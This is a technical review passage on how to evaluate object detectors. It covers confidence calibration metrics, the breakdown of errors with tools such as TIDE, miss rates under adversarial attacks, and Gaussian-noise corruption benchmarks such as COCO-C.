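Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with a confidence of about 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 with a confidence of about 0.4, of which 50 are correct. The gaps between confidence and precision are 0.20 and 0.10. Each bin holds half the boxes, so the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. The detector is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, but D-ECE ignores the direction of the gaps.

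The bins can also divide the boxes by position and size. Küppers and colleagues did this because they found that the error grows towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the sidewalk first appears.

Whether a detection counts as correct depends on the IoU threshold, so measured calibration does too. On COCO, Faster R-CNN had a D-ECE of 19.2% at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75, with the same boxes and scores.

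Oksuz and colleagues object that D-ECE ignores how well the correct boxes fit. Their localisation-aware version, LaECE, compares confidence with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes, and averages the error over classes so that common classes do not dominate. If 70 of 100 boxes are correct with a mean IoU of 0.8, the matching confidence is 0.56 under LaECE and 0.70 under D-ECE.

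They also showed that LaECE is easy to improve without making the detector better. Adding useless one-pixel boxes with a confidence of 0 to a detector's output improved LaECE and did not change AP. They therefore recommend removing low-scoring boxes with a threshold suited to each detector before measuring calibration.

Kuzucu and colleagues found that the usual practice of applying a confidence threshold of 0.30 to every detector distorts comparisons. RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of five detectors at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Their own measure, LaECE₀, also drops the IoU requirement for a correct box. Under this measure, a box's confidence should match its IoU with its object, and a false positive should have a confidence of 0.

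The difference matters when a disturbance moves a box slightly, say from an IoU of 0.52 to 0.48. With a match threshold of 0.5, the ideal score under D-ECE drops from 1 to 0, while under LaECE₀ it falls only from 0.52 to 0.48. But because LaECE₀ relies on IoU, it also penalizes small boxes more than large ones for the same localization error. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU is a poor measure of correctness for such tiny targets and replaces it with the normalized Wasserstein distance.

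Measured by LaECE₀, the calibration errors of 14 detectors on COCO ranged from 10.6% to 34.4%. Fitting a correction to held-out images, without changing the detectors, reduced all of them to between 6.7% and 8.9%. Errors computed under different rules are not comparable. For example, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a calibration error of 1.5% for Faster R-CNN on COCO, while Küppers and colleagues measured 19.2% after discarding boxes that scored below 0.3.

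It also matters whether an evaluator reads the scores before or after post-processing. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's scores for object classes were too low before post-processing and too high after it.

### Calibration on degraded images

A drop in confidence on a degraded image does not harm calibration if the boxes have become worse by a matching amount. Kuzucu and colleagues tested this on COCO images with added corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Deformable DETR's detection error (LRP) rose from 57.3% to 71.5%, but its calibration error (LaECE₀) rose only from 12.7% to 14.6%. On street scenes with simulated fog, LRP rose from 57.2% to 69.4% while LaECE₀ fell from 20.3% to 18.5%.

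The scores of the remaining boxes thus seem to have fallen roughly in step with their quality. However, the calibration error uses absolute gaps between score and quality, so it stays the same if overconfidence turns into equally large underconfidence. It also leaves out objects that the detector no longer finds.

However, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors run on images unlike their training data, concludes that detectors are often poorly calibrated on such images. The scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports D-ECE values of 5.5% to 8.7% on three shifted datasets for a detector built on an image-generating model. These are lower than for a Faster R-CNN baseline, so calibration also depends on the choice of detector.

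Confidence corrections fitted to one set of images do not always help on another. The correction that Kuzucu and colleagues fitted to clean COCO images still helped on corrupted ones, where the calibration error (LaECE₀) was 10.7% with it and 14.6% without it. On a set of photographs from a different source, the error was slightly higher with the correction (17.2%) than without it (16.4%).

Measuring this at a single threshold would repeat the problem with the fixed threshold of 0.30. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests 3D object detectors in conditions such as snow and altered brightness, and averages its calibration errors over all detection thresholds and several strengths of corruption.

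### When confidence should fall

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 on clean images, and 90 are correct. Under heavy noise, only 60 are correct. If the scores stay at 0.9, the detector looks perfectly robust in a test that measures confidence drops, but a system that relies on those scores will accept 40 wrong boxes. If the scores fall to 0.6, the same test shows a one-third loss of confidence, even though the scores correctly reflect the detector's lower accuracy.

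A fall in confidence is a fault when the boxes are as good as before. If an adversarial perturbation lowers the same 100 scores to 0.4 while 90 boxes remain correct, the detector has become badly underconfident, and a threshold of 0.5 removes all 90 correct boxes. The size of the drop does not show whether the fall is justified. Determining that requires measuring the share of correct boxes at each score after the disturbance, before applying any threshold.

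Even an appropriate fall in confidence loses correct detections if the threshold is not changed. Calibrated boxes with a score of 0.45 are correct 45% of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 discards all of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, which may well be different in fog.

With enough corruption, an image no longer contains the information a detector needs to find its objects. Oksuz and colleagues therefore let a detector reject the whole image without penalty at the highest corruption level, 5, but not at levels 1 and 3, where it should still find the objects.

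Confidence is a weak basis for deciding whether an image is corrupted, according to Becker, Weiss and colleagues (*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, 2026). They used the confidence of each image's top three detections to tell clean COCO images from corrupted ones. The best confidence-based AUROC at corruption level 5 was 77.7%, and the same detector reached only 52.9% at level 1, barely better than guessing. A separate component trained to recognize image degradation reached 88.6% at level 1 and 97.1% at level 5 in its best version.

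The low figure at level 1 may not be a defect, because mild corruption may leave most detections intact, in which case the scores should stay the same. Becker and colleagues measured whether a signal identifies degraded images, not whether it identifies wrong boxes, and they acknowledge that a degraded image may still be easy for the detector.

A more serious objection is that when an image is so degraded that the detector returns nothing, there is no score to average. An evaluator who skips such images leaves the worst failures out of the mean. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors also give no probability that a region is empty. An empty output therefore looks the same whether the photograph clearly shows an empty road or noise has hidden three cars.

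## How are missed objects, wrong classes and invented objects told apart?

A disturbance can lower mAP by making a detector miss objects, give them the wrong class, misplace their boxes or invent objects. mAP combines these errors into one number, so telling them apart requires other measures.

### One mAP, four failures

In a set of ten photographs with one car in each, a detector finds all ten cars on the clean images and nothing else, so its AP for cars is 1. At an IoU match threshold of 0.5, four quite different disturbances can each lower the AP to 0.5.

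The first removes the boxes for five cars and leaves the other five boxes unchanged. Precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.5, where the curve ends, so the area under it is 0.5.

In the second case, the detector still finds all ten cars but also predicts ten false boxes on empty stretches of road. Suppose that false and correct boxes alternate in the confidence ranking, starting with a false one. Precision is then 1/2 after the first correct box, 2/4 after the second and 10/20 after the last. Because precision is 0.5 at every recall level, AP is also 0.5.

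The third disturbance changes five labels from "car" to "truck" without moving any box. The test set contains no real trucks, so "truck" does not enter the mean over classes. The fourth moves five boxes until their IoU is 0.4 and gives them lower scores than the five good boxes. AP is 0.5 in both cases.

mAP can also miss a failure completely. *YOLOv3* (2018), the paper on the third version of the YOLO detector, describes two hypothetical detectors that return different boxes for the same two images and both get a perfect mAP, because only the order of the scores within each class counts. If the ten invented cars all scored lower than the ten real ones, AP would still be 1. A disturbance could scatter low-scoring invented objects over every image without changing mAP.

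### Sorting the false positives

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) was an early attempt to separate these errors. It classified a false positive as a localization error if it had the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, or if it was a second box on an object that already had one. If the box overlapped an object of another class by at least 0.1, the error was a confusion with either a similar class (a cat taken for a dog) or a dissimilar one. All other false positives were confusions with the background, which roughly correspond to invented objects.

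They applied this to two non-neural detectors on Pascal VOC. For each class, they looked only at the most confident predictions, taking as many as there were objects of that class. Few of the false positives were on empty background. Only 9% of one detector's confident false positives for animals were on background, and 71% of the other detector's false positives for cows were on similar animals. Removing every background error would have raised AP by about 0.02 for animals and 0.04 for vehicles.

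Hoiem and colleagues' result on missed objects matters more for robustness tests. The detectors failed to find 30% to 40% of objects even at low confidence. Lowering the required overlap from 50% to 10% reduced the number of misses by 40% to 85%, depending on the class and the detector. Many "missed" objects therefore had a box that was badly placed. A test that counts every unmatched object as undetected will report some of these displaced boxes as missing detections.

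### What each kind of error costs

The 2012 scheme has weaknesses, which Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out to fix. It needs a hand-made list of similar classes, its summary covers only false positives above a cut-off, and it treats a box that is both misplaced and mislabeled as a class error. TIDE is a program that sorts all false positives and all misses into six types, using only the detector's output and the ordinary annotations:

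| Error type | Condition | How TIDE repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | corrects the class |
| Localization | right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | moves the box onto the object |
| Both | another class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | deletes the box |
| Duplicate | right class and good fit, but a higher-scoring box already has the object | deletes the box |
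| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | deletes the box |
| Missed | object without a match and without a classification or localization error | removes the object from the ground-truth count |

TIDE measures how much each type of error matters by repairing all errors of that type and recomputing AP to find the gain. Counting the errors would not show this, since a false positive with a low score lowers AP less than one with a high score. For the ten cars, repairing a single type of error raises AP by 0.5 in each of the four outputs, which identifies the kind of failure.

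The repair for missed objects differs from the others. It does not add the missing box, because that box would need a confidence score, and Bolya and colleagues found that the choice of score determines the result. A score of 1 overstates the effect of misses, and the lowest possible score understates it for detectors that return many weak guesses.

When several types of error occur together, the AP lost to each depends on which others are present. In the street example from the first section, the only error on the clean image is the box on the bus shelter, a background error. Deleting it raises AP from 0.83 to 1, a gain of 0.17. If a disturbance also moves car B's box to an IoU of 0.49, AP falls to 0.50, as the first section showed. Correcting car B's box would then raise AP by 0.33, back to 0.83, while deleting the bus-shelter box would raise it by only 0.06, to 0.56. The gain from deleting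 the bus-shelter box has fallen by two thirds, although the box's position and score are unchanged.

Repairing each error alone gains 0.39 AP in total, although AP is 0.50 short of perfect, because repairing both at once gains more than the sum of the separate repairs. An older analysis tool for COCO avoids this gap by repairing the error types one after another and keeping each repair, so that the gains add up to the full amount. But the result then depends on the order. Repairing the bus-shelter box gains 0.17 if it comes last and only 0.06 if it comes first. Bolya and colleagues showed the same effect on real detections from Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. The COCO tool repairs background errors next to last, and when they moved that repair earlier, background errors appeared to matter far less.

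On COCO, Mask R-CNN has an AP of 61.7 out of 100 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Missed objects lower AP by 7.0 points, localization errors by 6.2, background mistaken for objects by 4.1 and classification errors by 3.3. At an IoU threshold of 0.9, with the same boxes, AP is 12.0. Localization errors then lower AP by 55.1 points and classification errors by 0.2. A fall in mAP50-95 therefore reflects misplaced boxes much more than a fall in mAP50 does.

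AP can stay nearly the same while some types of error increase and others decrease. One method rescores Mask R-CNN's outlines by how well they are likely to fit the object. It raised AP at the 0.5 threshold only from 58.1 to 58.3, but the AP lost to localization errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8, while the AP lost to classification errors, background errors and missed objects rose.

### Where the labels mislead

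TIDE counts a wrong class as a classification error only if the box still fits the object. If an attack turns a car into a "truck" and also pushes the box to an IoU of 0.4, TIDE classes the box as a "both" error and also counts the car as missed. An attack that changes classes and displaces boxes can therefore look like one that removes detections altogether.

TIDE also works only from the final output, so it does not show which part of the detector failed. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined detectors from the inside and found that TIDE's localization errors come mostly from failures in the part that assigns classes. For example, NMS can keep a worse box because the well-placed one scored too low. A rise in localization errors after a perturbation is therefore weak evidence that it moved any box.

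Ground truth annotations are also a source of error. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident errors of each type on COCO. Of the background errors, or invented objects, 57 involved wrong or ambiguous annotations, such as an object nobody had marked or a mannequin that might count as a person. The count was 66 for the "both" type, 32 for localization and 7 for classification. If noise makes the detector drop one of these debatable background detections, the measured background error falls and the detector appears to improve, though it may have lost a real object. Since these are the errors with the highest scores, the proportions are probably lower among ordinary errors.

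### Miss rate and false positives per image

Studies of pedestrian detection often report two counts instead of AP. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) gives the definitions from Caltech, a widely used pedestrian benchmark:

Miss rate = missed objects / all ground-truth objects

False positives per image = false positives / number of images

The numbers of missed objects and false positives both depend on the confidence threshold. To compare detectors, evaluators often fix the number of false positives per image and compare the miss rates. The 2015 paper treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable setting for a real-world system. That is one false box in every ten images, or three per second from a camera that takes 30 images per second.

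*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) averages the miss rate over nine rates of false positives per image. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), these run from 0.01 to 1 in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The result, called the log-average miss rate, is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates.

Holding the number of false positives constant in a robustness test effectively sets a new confidence threshold for the disturbed images. If noise halves every score, the threshold can be halved too, and the miss rate does not change. A camera system on the road keeps its old threshold, so it misses more objects when scores drop.

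Invented objects can also raise the miss rate. In the second of the ten-car outputs, the detector finds every car, but false and correct boxes alternate when ranked by confidence. At 0.1 false positives per image, the evaluator can accept only one false box across the ten photographs. It therefore keeps only the top two boxes, one false and one correct, and the miss rate is 0.9. The miss rate is only 0.5 for the output in which the detector actually misses five cars.

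It is safer to report both missed objects and false positives at the threshold the system uses. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, report both beside mAP for attacks on a detector of ships in radar images. Their own attack raises the miss rate from 0.040 to 0.413 and false positives per image from 0.043 to 1.021.

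Among the weaker attacks in the same comparison, DPatch looks more harmful than RobustDPatch by mAP50 (90.4 against 92.2). But RobustDPatch causes more misses (a miss rate of 0.087 against 0.065) and more false positives (0.143 per image against 0.052). The rankings can disagree without either being wrong, because mAP covers all confidence thresholds and the other two measures use only one. The numbers are small, however, with about 5 false positives for DPatch and 14 for RobustDPatch on 100 test images.

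A false positive in these counts may be an invented ship or a box that fits a real one badly. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* addresses this by counting "ghost detections" per image separately from other false positives, on the grounds that not all false positives are equally disruptive. It also computes separate miss rates for several categories of ground-truth pedestrians.

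### Splitting the drop under attack

Winter and colleagues drew on the 2012 scheme and TIDE when they designed two measures for adversarial attacks. One of them, APloc, is the AP computed after merging all classes into one. A "truck" box that fits a car then counts as correct, so changing labels alone does not lower APloc.

The classification success ratio (CSR) is meant to measure whether a detector labels objects correctly. For each ground-truth object, the evaluator takes the most confident box that overlaps it sufficiently and checks whether the box has the right class. CSR is the fraction of all ground-truth objects that pass this check.

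They describe CSR as independent of localization failures, but the division by all objects contradicts this. An object with no box cannot pass the check, so every missed or badly misplaced object lowers CSR as much as a wrong label does. The ten-car outputs make this visible:

| Effect of the disturbance | AP for cars | Miss rate | False positives per image | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
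| five cars vanish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ten invented cars | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| five cars become "trucks" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| five boxes move too far | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CSR is 0.5 when cars vanish, even though the detector correctly labeled every car it found. Together, APloc and CSR identify the class flips and the invented cars, but neither metric differs between vanished cars and misplaced boxes, which can be told apart by their false positives.

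Dividing by the number of located objects instead would measure only whether the labels are correct. The output with five missed cars would then score 5/5, and the output with five cars labelled "truck" would score 5/10. However, this score would have the same survivor bias as mean IoU, since a detector that loses all its difficult objects could appear to classify better.

With that reservation, the measures do tell the attacks apart. For YOLOv3, trained on COCO and tested on Pascal VOC with an IoU threshold of 0.5, Winter and colleagues report these values, with the relative drop in brackets:

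| Attack | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD (ε = 30) | 19.3 (−74.5%) | 64.1 (−19.5%) | 42.0 (−51.0%) |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 6.6 (−91.3%) | 5.2 (−93.5%) | 25.6 (−70.2%) |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 (−16.0%) | 71.6 (−10.1%) | 76.0 (−11.4%) |

EBAD aims to make detectors mislabel objects, and its results show that it does, even though CSR doesn't separate misses from mislabeling. AP cannot be higher than the share of objects found, so an APloc of 64.1 means that at least 64% of the objects still had a well-placed box. Only 42% had a well-placed box whose top class was correct, so at least 22% of all objects were located but mislabeled. mAP fell by three quarters, but that drop alone could also mean that the detector missed most of the objects.

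OSFD does not target any particular failure. It cut YOLOv3's APloc by 93.5%, but the detector still located and correctly labeled 25.6% of the objects, about five times the remaining APloc, so the drop is not the share of objects lost. APloc can be that much lower only if large numbers of false boxes outrank the correct ones. The attack therefore caused many false detections as well as many missed or mislabeled objects.

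PhantomSponges computes one perturbation for all images, designed to add invented objects while keeping the real ones. Based on the ten-car table, APloc should fall and CSR should stay steady. On YOLOv3, however, CSR fell by 11.4%, slightly more than the 10.1% fall in APloc. Some real objects evidently lost their correct detection, but CSR cannot show whether they vanished, moved or changed class. The modest fall in APloc also does not show that the detector invented few objects, since low-ranked false boxes barely affect it. The attack's original paper reports the number of added boxes, which would show how many objects were invented.

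### Which objects changed?

All these measures summarize the clean and the disturbed images separately. A detector that finds 700 of 1,000 objects before a disturbance and 600 afterward may have lost 100 objects, or lost 150 and found 50 that it had missed before.

*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compares two sets of detections object by object. Its program matches each set to the same ground truth and sorts the objects into four groups: found in both sets, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither. It then gives each unmatched object an error type from TIDE. If a detector found an object in the clean image but lost it in the noisy one, the error type shows whether the box got the wrong class, moved too far or disappeared. Unlike TIDE, the program can also link a box that is both misplaced and mislabeled to its object, so the object need not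 count as missed.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN with an image-processing network designed for robustness. They compared its detections object by object on COCO images before and after adding Gaussian noise at severity 3, the middle of five levels. The changes in mAP and TIDE errors showed that the noise still strongly affected the detector. The object-by-object comparison also showed that the detector found some objects only after the noise was added, which neither mAP nor the TIDE errors could show. Theodoridis and colleagues call this neither intuitive nor expected.

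Some gains of this kind are probably due to chance. A box with an IoU of 0.49 needs to move only slightly to pass a threshold of 0.5, and a small change in scores can make NMS keep a better box than before. The COCO protocol also allows up to 100 boxes per image, so an object can count as found because of a box with a confidence too low for any deployed system to accept. Repeating the test with fresh noise would help identify chance gains, since chance is unlikely to explain an object that is found with every draw.

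In the street example, the AP loss that TIDE assigned to the bus-shelter box fell although the box had not changed. Similarly, a lower background loss on noisy images may mean that the detector invented fewer objects, or only that other errors grew. Following individual objects from the clean image to the noisy one avoids this problem for misses and class flips, but not for invented objects, because the comparison starts from the ground truth, which does not contain them. Including them would require matching the boxes from the noisy image directly to those from the clean one. Theodoridis and colleagues leave that to future work because they see no well-defined way to do it.

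## How does Gaussian noise degrade detectors?

Gaussian noise lowers mAP more as σ increases, and at the strongest standard setting some detectors find almost nothing. The size of the drop also depends on the detector and on easily overlooked test details, such as whether the tester adds the noise before or after resizing the image.

### The standard test

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that many later studies follow. The paper took 15 image corruptions at five severity levels from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, and adapted them to images of any size. The corruptions include Gaussian noise, two other kinds of noise, several blurs, fog, snow and JPEG compression. Applying every corruption at every severity to the test images of Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, produced PASCAL-C,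 COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

Two numbers summarise the result. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the detector's score P over all corruptions c and severities s:

mPC = (1/15) × sum over c of [(1/5) × sum over s of P(c, s)]

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the score on clean images:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P is mAP50 on Pascal VOC and mAP50-95 on the other two datasets. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C, which contains many small objects.

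Gaussian noise is only one of the 15 corruptions averaged in mPC. A detector that averages 18 on the other 14 and detects nothing under Gaussian noise would still have an mPC of 16.8. Drawing conclusions about noise therefore requires the separate scores for Gaussian noise.

COCO-C also refers to more than one dataset. Oksuz and colleagues built a version in which each image gets one corruption at one severity, while another group used the name for COCO images with simulated camera faults. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) list these variants in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* and warn that severity numbers are not comparable across benchmarks.

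### How strong is each severity?

Becker and colleagues measured how far each corruption changes COCO images, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −20 × log10(root mean square change)

so a lower PSNR means a stronger disturbance. The root mean square change is a little smaller than σ because clipping cuts off part of the noise. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, clipping reduces the mean squared change from σ² to about σ² × (1 − 1.06σ). Solving this for σ gives the estimates in the last two columns:

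| Severity | Measured PSNR | Root mean square change (0 to 255) | Estimated σ (0 to 1) | Estimated σ (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 dB | 19 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 2 | 19.0 dB | 29 | 0.12 | 31 |
| 3 | 15.8 dB | 41 | 0.18 | 46 |
| 4 | 13.1 dB | 56 | 0.26 | 66 |
| 5 | 10.6 dB | 75 | 0.38 | 97 |

σ grows by a factor of roughly 1.5 from one severity level to the next. Theodoridis and colleagues compared detections object by object at severity 3. This is already heavy noise, with about a third of all pixel values moving by more than 46 steps out of 255 before clipping.

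The same severity label can mean much weaker noise elsewhere. A port of the ImageNet-C functions in yamle, a machine-learning code library, sets σ to 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 for images 64 pixels wide, so severity 5 there is about as strong as severity 3 on COCO. A set of distortions for studying how people judge image quality has five levels of "white noise", the strongest with a PSNR of 20.5 dB, which is between severities 1 and 2 in the table. If a paper reports a detector's mAP "under severity 5 noise" without giving σ, readers may not know how strong the noise was.

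### When the relative score favors the worse detector

Suppose detector A has a clean mAP of 50 and an mPC of 25, and detector B has a clean mAP of 20 and an mPC of 14. A's rPC is 50% and B's is 70%, so B is more robust by rPC. But A performs better on clean images and, averaged over the corruptions, on corrupted images too.

Michaelis and colleagues found such a case when they trained one Faster R-CNN on ordinary COCO images and another on "stylized" copies, in which an algorithm had replaced the textures with those of randomly chosen paintings. The model trained on stylized images had a higher rPC (65.6% against 50.2%) but a lower mPC (14.1 against 18.2) and a much lower clean score (21.5 against 36.3). On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, stylized training raised both rPC and mPC, so a higher rPC can also accompany better performance on corrupted images.

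Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and publish rPC beside it. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) treats rPC as the measure of robustness, because a detector with a high mPC may lose accuracy faster than one with a low mPC. Both approaches are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Someone choosing a detector for a noisy camera needs its score on noisy images, and relying on rPC alone can lead to the wrong choice.

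The measured degradation depends on whether one counts the points lost or the share of the clean score retained. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), its clean mAP on COCO rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. The loss in points was almost the same, 18.1 and 17.9. But rPC, the share of clean mAP retained, rose from 50.2% to 56.6%, so the larger model is more robust only by the relative measure.

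### Results for Gaussian noise alone

Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, tested three detectors that look for whatever object names a user types in, instead of a fixed list of classes. They had not trained the models on COCO-C or adapted them to it. For each image, the text prompt listed the categories actually present, which makes the task easier than searching for all 80 COCO classes at once. Their mAP50-95 scores under Gaussian noise were:

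| Severity | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 26.4 | 39.3 | 48.4 (copied from its own paper) |
| 1 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| mean of 1 to 5 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 18.2 |

The ranking at severity 5 is the reverse of the ranking at severity 1, which averaging over the five levels hides. YOLO-World leads at severity 1 and comes last at severity 5, where it keeps about 5% of its clean score. The conflict between mPC and rPC also appears within this single corruption, since YOLO-World has a higher average than OWL-ViT (15.7 against 14.2) but keeps a smaller share of its clean score (40% against 54%).

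Grounding DINO's clean mAP of 48.4 was copied and is not comparable with the other clean scores in its column. The mildest brightening left it with an mAP of only 26.1, but lowered OWL-ViT's by about 3 points and YOLO-World's by about 6. A 22-point loss from mild brightening is implausible, so Grounding DINO would probably have scored far below 48.4 on clean images in this setup. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, it keeps 26% of the copied clean score, or about half of its score on slightly brightened images. With either baseline, its decline from severity 1 to 5 is much gentler than that of the other two detectors, but its rPC cannot be determined from these data.

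Under noise, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World seem to lose objects, mislabel them or rank false boxes above them, while the boxes that still count as correct fit about as well as before. If noise mostly made the boxes fit less well, mAP50-95 would fall faster than mAP50. For OWL-ViT, mAP50-95 is 62% of mAP50 on clean images and 61% at severity 5. For YOLO-World, the share goes from 77% to 75%. Survivor bias may partly explain this stable fit. Grounding DINO's share falls somewhat more, from 74% at severity 1 to 66% at severity 5.

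In their work on self-aware detection, Becker and colleagues tested four newer detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR (a fast relative of DETR), on corrupted COCO images. They used an input size of 640 pixels and a confidence threshold of 0.001. The mAP of all four fell with each increase in severity, but each image received one corruption from a mixed set, so these results combine noise, blur and weather. Their component trained to spot degraded images separated images with Gaussian noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.9% even at severity 1.

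*OD-VIRAT* (2025), a surveillance footage benchmark, tested six detector configurations under Gaussian noise at the five severities. At severity 5, Deformable DETR's mAP fell to about a third of its clean value. On COCO, OWL-ViT's fell to about a sixth and YOLO-World's to about a nineteenth. Detector design alone may not explain this gap, because the datasets and training also differ. The images matter as well. In the infrared benchmark *WiSE-OD* (2025), noise did more damage than other corruptions on one of the two datasets, which the paper attributes to the low quality of the original images.

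### Equal changes, unequal damage

PSNR measures how much an image's pixels change, which poorly predicts how much a detector's accuracy drops. On COCO images at severity 5, brightening changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does (9.4 dB against 10.6 dB, where lower means more change), yet YOLO-World has an mAP of 23.4 on the brightened images and only 2.1 on the noisy ones.

Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern for Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC. The detector tended to keep slightly more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). They explain that fog and brightness shift large areas together and leave local structure intact, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels but has a drastic effect. Gaussian noise also disrupts local structure, because it changes the differences between neighboring pixels that a network uses to detect edges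 and textures.

### Before or after resizing

Detectors usually resize an image to a fixed input size. If the tester adds noise and then shrinks the image by averaging blocks of pixels, some of the noise cancels out. The average of n independent noise values with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging 2 × 2 blocks, which halves the image's width and height, also halves the noise's standard deviation.

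Shrinking a 1,280-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels wide reduces severity 5 noise from σ = 0.38 to about 0.19, which is close to severity 3. Adding the same noise after resizing leaves σ at 0.38.

*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) added noise to its own dataset before resizing the images with area interpolation, which averages pixels and so smoothed out part of the noise. The paper added noise to COCO images already at their final size, which it describes as potentially more disruptive. A detector's robustness on the two datasets is therefore not directly comparable, even at the same nominal noise level.

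Clipping brightens black areas and darkens white ones by about 0.4σ on average. This shift is about 8 steps out of 255 at severity 1 and 39 at severity 5, where it reduces the difference between black and white from 255 to about 178. Resizing smooths the grain by averaging pixels, but it does not restore the lost contrast.

### Noise in the training data

A detector that has seen Gaussian noise in training will usually do better on a Gaussian noise test. Michaelis and colleagues therefore ask users not to train on any of the 15 corruptions, and provide four others, including speckle noise, for tuning a model before the final test.

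They also cite work on image classifiers in which training on one type of corruption did not help with other types. A good score after such training may therefore show only that the detector has learned to handle this particular noise. Their stylized images avoid this problem because they contain none of the tested corruptions. Adding them to the ordinary training images raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on COCO-C from 18.2 to 20.4 but lowered its clean mAP from 36.3 to 34.6.

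### How many draws?

The imgaug library, which includes the benchmark's corruptions, lets users set a random seed so that two detectors can run on exactly the same noisy images. This makes the comparison fair for that noise, but a different seed could still change the result.

One noise draw gives little information about how reliably a detector finds a particular object. Suppose a car's confidence score under noise averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across draws and a roughly normal distribution. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the car in about 73% of draws. Because each draw records only whether the car was found or missed, estimating this rate from 10 draws gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 100 draws, the standard error falls to about 4 points.

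mAP over thousands of images is much more stable, since every image gets its own noise and the differences largely cancel. A tester can run five draws, compute the standard deviation s of the five mAP scores, and then choose the number of draws K for a margin of error h:

K = (2s / h)²

If a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points across noise draws, 4 draws give a margin of about ±0.2 and 16 give about ±0.1. Repeats would be needed to confirm a difference of 0.2 points between two detectors, but not a difference of 5. In Chhipa and colleagues' study, Grounding DINO's mAP50 rises from 26.2 at severity 2 to 27.3 at severity 3. Scores from repeated draws would show whether that rise is due to chance.

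A useful report gives the mean, the standard deviation and the number of draws, and for individual objects the share of draws in which the detector found them. It also states what varied between runs. *WiSE-OD* reports spreads for Gaussian noise that range from ±0.07 to ±7.45 points. Noise draws over a whole test set are unlikely to produce a spread of 7 points, but differences between separately trained models could. Estimating how the score would change with other photographs requires resampling the test images, because repeating the noise leaves the photographs the same.

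### Is the noise realistic?

He et al. attribute Gaussian noise in photographs to the level of illumination and the temperature of the sensor, and shot noise to the fact that light arrives in discrete units. Becker et al. class both as noise that originates in the sensor, but shot noise differs in that its variance depends on brightness.

If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the actual count has a variance of N and a standard deviation of √N. A bright pixel with 10,000 photons varies by about 100, and a dark one with 100 photons by about 10. Electronic noise adds a roughly constant variance, so the total variance is approximately a × brightness + b. The Gaussian test uses the same σ for every pixel, which corresponds to a = 0.

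The dependence of noise on brightness matters less in finished photographs than in raw sensor data. Cameras store brightness on a curve close to a square root, and a small change ΔN in the photon count N changes √N by about ΔN / (2√N). The typical fluctuation is ΔN = √N, so √N changes by about 1/2 at every brightness. The curve therefore removes most of the dependence, except in deep shadows, where electronic noise dominates.

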